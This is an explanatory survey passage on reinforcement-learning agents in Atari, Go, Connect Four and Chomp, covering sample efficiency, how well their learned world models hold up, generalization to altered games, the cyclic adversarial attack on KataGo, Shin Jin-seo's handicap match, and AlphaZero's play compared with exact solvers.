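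**Bigger networks and more replay.** BBF, which Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network. It does not use search or train on imagined play. It updates its network eight times per decision, while DQN updates once every four decisions. To keep so many updates from ruining the network, it regularly resets part of the weights. BBF's average over the middle half of its scores was slightly above human level. Schwarzer and colleagues removed the noisy layers that BBF's predecessor had used for exploration because the layers did not improve performance, and suggested that the noise might cause too much exploration by adding to policy churn.

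**More stable updates.** More replay helps only if the network can learn stably from the extra updates. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, for 5 million frames, or 23 hours of play. The plain agent improved with up to two updates per decision, stayed level up to four and then got worse. Another version rescaled the signals inside the network using the current batch of data and kept the size of the weights fixed. At eight updates per decision, its average score during training was 11.5 times that of the plain agent at DQN's usual update rate. With eight updates per decision and batches of 32, the agent uses each transition about 256 times.

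The opposite extreme is to use each transition once and then discard it, which suits small devices with little memory. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as severely inefficient with data. It added a second task, in which the network predicts its own internal description of the next five screens, and the agents learned faster in most Atari games. EfficientZero and KataGo also used extra predictions to learn more from each observation.

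### Are the learned models any good?

The success of the model-based agents suggests that their models of the games are accurate enough to practice in. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on five such agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained each agent within the Atari 100k budget, froze its model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside the frozen model. They then had the new policy play the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

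| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in its frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. The result extends beyond Pong. For each of the four agents that Lu and colleagues tested on all 26 games, the new policies did worse in at least 22 games. They trained each original agent only once, so small differences between agents mean little, but the drop in Pong is too large and consistent to be chance.

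Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly supplies extra training examples close to what the agent is already doing, while fresh data from the real game keep correcting the model. If so, imagined play is similar to replay, since both let an agent learn more from each real decision. A further test partly supported this suggestion. When they froze the models partway through training and let the policy continue to learn, two of the five agents clearly got worse, while one did not.

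If the explanation is right, such a model does little to help an agent find something new, because it is reliable only for play similar to its training data. Results from two games support this. In Freeway, some agents never got the chicken across the road, so neither the original policy nor the new one scored. In Private Eye, some agents collected the small reward in the first scene and got no further.

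### Whether better exploration brought the gains

In most of these experiments, the gains came from learning more from the same data. The clearest exception is KataGo's change to exploration, which gave the smallest gain of Wu's six changes. BBF used less deliberate exploration than its predecessor and performed better.

This evidence comes from games where random play finds rewards quickly. The Atari 100k benchmark includes only two of the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had singled out for their rare rewards, Freeway and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, which the benchmark leaves out, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. That is more steps than the benchmark allows, so no improvement in learning alone would be enough.

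The small budget of experience also makes exploration harder in some games that simple methods solve with long training. With epsilon-greedy exploration alone, DQN eventually plays Freeway about as well as a person. But in two hours of play, an agent whose early guesses happen to be wrong may never score a point.

### How quickly people learn

People may need less practice than the tester's two hours. In 2017, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues published learning curves for people playing several Atari games, in *Human Learning in Atari*. People learned to play well in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours.

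One explanation is that people already know a great deal before they begin. They expect a ladder to be for climbing and a skull to be dangerous, and they assume that things that look alike behave alike. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured the value of this knowledge with a simple platform game that people normally finished in about two minutes. When the researchers changed the graphics so that players could no longer use some of this knowledge, but left the underlying game the same, people needed more than 20 minutes. General expectations, such as that the world consists of objects, mattered more than knowing what a particular object was.

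Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster in that game. This explains some of DQN's disadvantage of 460 to 1, but probably not all of it. Even the players with the altered graphics learned in well under an hour, but they still knew things that no change of graphics could remove, such as what a video game is and that it usually has a goal. The experiment also used only one small game, so the factor of ten may not hold for Breakout or Seaquest.

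### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing DQN's learning speed with the human tester's is unfair to DQN, because the tester already had decades of experience seeing, moving and playing. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than MuZero's 93,000 hours of a single Atari game. DQN started each of its 49 games with random weights, so it could not carry anything over from one game to the next.

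The comparison is fair for someone who wants to use the method outside a simulator, because the number of real interactions matters most there, and DQN needed a great many. A robot that needs 926 hours of practice for each task will wear out its parts, whether or not a person had a head start.

Like DQN, BBF and EfficientZero start from random weights, but they reach roughly the tester's level on a typical Atari 100k game after about as much practice as the tester had. A large part of DQN's 460 to 1 disadvantage in practice was therefore due to its inefficient learning rule rather than its lack of human knowledge.

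The saving in experience is smaller than it looks, however, because researchers use many runs to find settings that learn quickly. Palenicek and colleagues compared five versions of C51 at six update rates, with three runs on each of 26 games. That makes 2,340 runs, or about six years of play, to find out how an agent can learn more from 23 hours. The resulting agent starts each game with random weights, but its design reflects experience with the same 26 games. A fairer test would give it two hours with a game its designers had never used.

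## Tests against changed games, adversarial opponents and exact solutions

An agent learns only about the situations it reaches through exploration. Its ordinary score is a poor measure of how varied those situations were, because the test games closely resemble the training games. Researchers have therefore tested agents in conditions that did not arise in their own play, such as altered games and opponents that look for weaknesses.

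### Memorized games and sticky actions

The original Atari emulator had no randomness, and in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how well a program can score by exploiting this. The Brute stores every action sequence it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards. In each new game it replays the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action that may lead to a better one. It learns nothing that would help in a slightly different game, yet it had beaten the best learning agents of its time in 45 of 55 games.

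The Brute explores much like an epsilon-greedy agent, making small random departures from the best behavior it knows. DeepMind started each of DQN's test games with a random number of idle moves, but this is a weak safeguard against memorization like the Brute's. The game is deterministic after the idle moves, so with at most 30 of them there are only about 30 different games to memorize.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions instead, where the emulator has a 25% chance at every frame of repeating its previous action. With a frame skip of four, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, and one time in 256 it never takes effect. If a memorized sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on schedule is about 3 in 10 trillion. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for a delay of a frame or two.

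The Brute's scores collapsed under sticky actions, while DQN and a linear learner lost much less. DQN had therefore learned to respond to the game, at least near its usual path. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from one human demonstration was more like the Brute and lost most of its score under sticky actions.

Sticky actions push an agent only slightly off course. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran a harder test, starting games from positions in a human expert's play. DQN's median human-normalized score fell by about half, to 47.5%, and Double DQN's fell by about a quarter. These games also lasted longer than the usual test games, so unfamiliar positions may not account for the whole drop.

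### Slightly altered Atari games

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes and difficulty settings, and Machado and colleagues made these available to researchers. In 2018 Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents trained in one mode of a game often did badly in another. Standard methods for reducing overfitting helped somewhat.

A 2025 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on Atari games that had been made easier by changing the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it hits the ball, until the ball comes back. People find this no harder than ordinary Pong, but the agents did much worse. Across games, algorithms and network designs, the agents' performance dropped sharply on the simplified versions, while people's did not.

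In Pong, the likely reason is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. The researchers call this a *shortcut*, a rule that works in training for the wrong reason.

Several of the same researchers later rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit the rules. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 15 of these games, with three runs of 10 million steps each, and tested them on altered versions without further training. The changes ranged from new colors to different rules, including some that turned bonuses into penalties. Most changes lowered the scores, and they rarely raised them. Turning a bonus into a penalty would mislead a person too at first, so the resulting drops are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the drops on simplified games.

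An agent trained on the original emulator does not automatically play well on the rebuilt games, even though the rules are meant to be the same. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to trained policies being sensitive to small implementation details. New agents trained on the rebuilt games learned at a similar pace to those trained on the originals and found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

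Better exploration would fix some of these failures but not others. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen to rescue a young kangaroo, but agents often stay near the bottom and collect points by punching monkeys. An agent that explored the training game further could find the better strategy. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball whatever the agent does. More exploration of the same game would provide few examples in which the paddle doesn't follow the ball, so the agent needs training on varied games instead.

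The learned models that Lu and colleagues tested in Pong were similarly narrow. The picture stayed consistent when each agent played inside its own model, but when a separately trained policy played instead, paddles vanished and one model stopped responding properly to the player's actions.

### An adversary for KataGo

A Go program trained by self-play has only itself as an opponent, so even after millions of games it may never have encountered a strategy that it would not play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for such strategies by training a program to beat KataGo.

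The *adversary* was a program trained to play against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. The training method was similar to AlphaZero's. The main difference is that AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, whereas the adversary's search used KataGo's network. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

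The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass before capturing them. Human players would count those stones as dead, but under the computer rules used in training, KataGo lost because of them. Many Go players did not accept this as a real weakness, so the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, then trained an adversary again.

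The next adversary won by ordinary captures. It uses what the paper calls a *cyclic* attack:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

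KataGo could save the ring for much of this time, but it estimates its winning chances at close to 100% until a few moves before the capture.

The adversary won every game against KataGo playing without search, and more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of the games. Longer searches did not help much because the network misjudged the ring of stones in nearly every position, so averaging over more positions could not remove the error.

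The adversary plays badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. The weakness it exploits is simple enough for a person to use without a computer's help during the game. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, reports that an American amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in February 2023, although the English headline names the wrong winner. The amateur was Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers on the adversarial study.

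### Whether defenses hold

KataGo's developers added positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the program learned to resist the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published by Tom Tseng and colleagues in 2024, tested this defense and two others by training a new adversary against each.

| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the cyclic attack | 91% |
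| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were again cyclic, but with different shapes and timing. The defended programs had learned to recognize particular versions of the attack, but not that rings of stones in general can be captured. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the three defenses is reliable, even for a program far stronger than people in a game with fixed rules.

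### Missing exploration or the wrong network?

One explanation of the flaw is that self-play never explored these positions properly. Punishing a careless ring takes a plan of dozens of moves, which KataGo rates as bad at almost every step. Noise in the search can lead KataGo to try one unusual move, but the same mistaken network then evaluates it. If neither copy of KataGo detects the danger, neither attacks the ring, so the games end as the network predicted and training reinforces the error.

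The other explanation is the network's design. Each convolutional layer covers only small neighborhoods, so the network has to compute the safety of a long chain of stones step by step along the chain. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that this calculation goes wrong when the chain forms a ring, because information can travel all the way around it and the network may count the same empty points more than once.

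The transformer experiment is evidence that the second explanation is incomplete. A transformer can directly combine information from any parts of the board, yet the transformer program had the same kind of weakness after learning by self-play. The convolutional design may make the error worse, but the error can also occur without it.

The success of the adversary supports the first explanation. It used the same kind of search and noise as KataGo, and these were enough to find the flaw once the opponent was a fixed program that had it. Self-play therefore missed the flaw because it lacked an opponent with an incentive to look for it, not because its exploration rule was too simple. It also helped that the adversary faced gradually stronger versions of KataGo, since it could find its first wins against a weak version and build on them.

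Missing data is only part of the explanation, because the networks also generalized poorly from the examples they had. The defended versions of KataGo were trained on many cyclic positions and still lost to new variations, whereas a person who has understood one such capture can usually recognize the next. More varied self-play would probably expose more weaknesses, but each may need many examples to repair.

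### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Three games in Seoul in July 2026 tested how large KataGo's advantage is over a top player who tries to win by playing good Go. Its opponent was Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, so he played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo won by resignation after 245 moves |
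| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves |

The first result comes from *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), which presents the match as the first symbolic contest of its kind since Lee Sedol's. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes the second game and the time limits. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

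Shin tried to protect the initial lead by avoiding complicated fights. In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-studied corner sequence to use up board space and leave KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening, but Shin later thought the game might be lost. The third game was calmer. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin attacked at move 80, turned the resulting strength in the center into territory and checked the score repeatedly until the end.

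The handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 17 to 18.5 points at the start. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo outplayed Shin even in these losses, gaining roughly 13 or 14 points in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third. These gains are only a rough measure of strength, because a player who is ahead may sensibly give up a few points for safety, and KataGo gives more weight to winning than to the size of the margin.

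The match suggests that two stones is roughly the right handicap between Shin and KataGo at 20 seconds per move. Shin did better than people had expected. 观察者网 cites Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and that observers would have considered a single win for Shin a success.

Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap. A player with only a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. KataGo would be stronger with more time or faster hardware, so a human might need a larger handicap against the program at its best. The result is not evidence that a human could beat KataGo in an even game, the kind that Lee Sedol and Ke Jie played against AlphaGo.

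Pelrine defeated KataGo three years before Shin, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to do so. Shin's success measures KataGo's usual strength against good play, while Pelrine's measures how badly it can fail against a strategy absent from its training.

羊城晚报 explains that when KataGo leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply, which puts the human under pressure and makes it better to avoid a fight. This assumption is usually sensible, but it is wrong in a cyclic attack, where leaving the ring undefended is a mistake by KataGo.

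### AlphaZero against exact solutions

Nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, so even an unbeaten Go program could be making mistakes that no opponent can punish. In smaller games, a computer can calculate the best moves exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp, and compared its moves with those of exact solvers.

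In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board. Each choice removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

The first player can always win from a full board. Suppose the player starts by taking only the bottom right square. If this is a mistake, the opponent has a winning reply. But any reply also removes the bottom right square, so the first player could have made that move at the start and reached the same position. This proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it.

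On a square Chomp board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, AlphaZero found the winning move whenever there was one. It did much worse on 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards, where the mirroring strategy doesn't work.

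Kong and colleagues also trained a version with the solver's best moves as extra training targets, keeping the self-play, search and network design the same. Each full-game figure covers 60 games from three training runs, and the last column uses a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
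|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | AlphaZero | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | AlphaZero | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | with solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

Playing a whole game without a mistake is a demanding standard. These Connect Four games last roughly 36 moves, and a player who chose the best move 98% of the time would play perfectly in only about half of them. The Connect Four solver also ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may still have been winning moves. But in a sample game the position swung between winning, drawn and losing, so some of the program's mistakes did change the result with best play. Kong and colleagues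 describe ordinary AlphaZero as a strong player in both games. This is plausible for Connect Four, but it is hard to call the program strong at Chomp when it finds the right move less than half the time on the larger board.

AlphaZero's first move was wrong in every Chomp game on the two rectangular boards, and it usually played well only after the board had become small. A winning first move gains little if the player later makes a mistake, so random exploration of single moves gives a weak signal about which one is right. The player would have to find the whole sequence of correct moves, as in Atari's hard-exploration games.

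Self-play can also leave a mistake undetected when the opponent doesn't exploit it. In Connect Four, players won from 14% of the positions that the solver classed as lost for them. AlphaZero's value network trains on these results, so it learns to rate some lost positions as good. The same could happen in Go with a ring of stones that neither copy attacks.

The solver's moves raised the scores without any change to the network's design, so AlphaZero's failures in Chomp were largely due to its training signal. On the 10 by 11 board, the improved program played 60 perfect games from the usual start but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, so it had learned to win from the usual start more reliably than to play correctly from any position.

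Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search or the size of the network, so they cannot rule out that changing either would have closed the gap. They also did not test Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's method of starting self-play from a wide range of earlier positions. Testing it would help show how much of the failure comes from exploration alone, because it changes which positions come up in self-play without providing correct answers.
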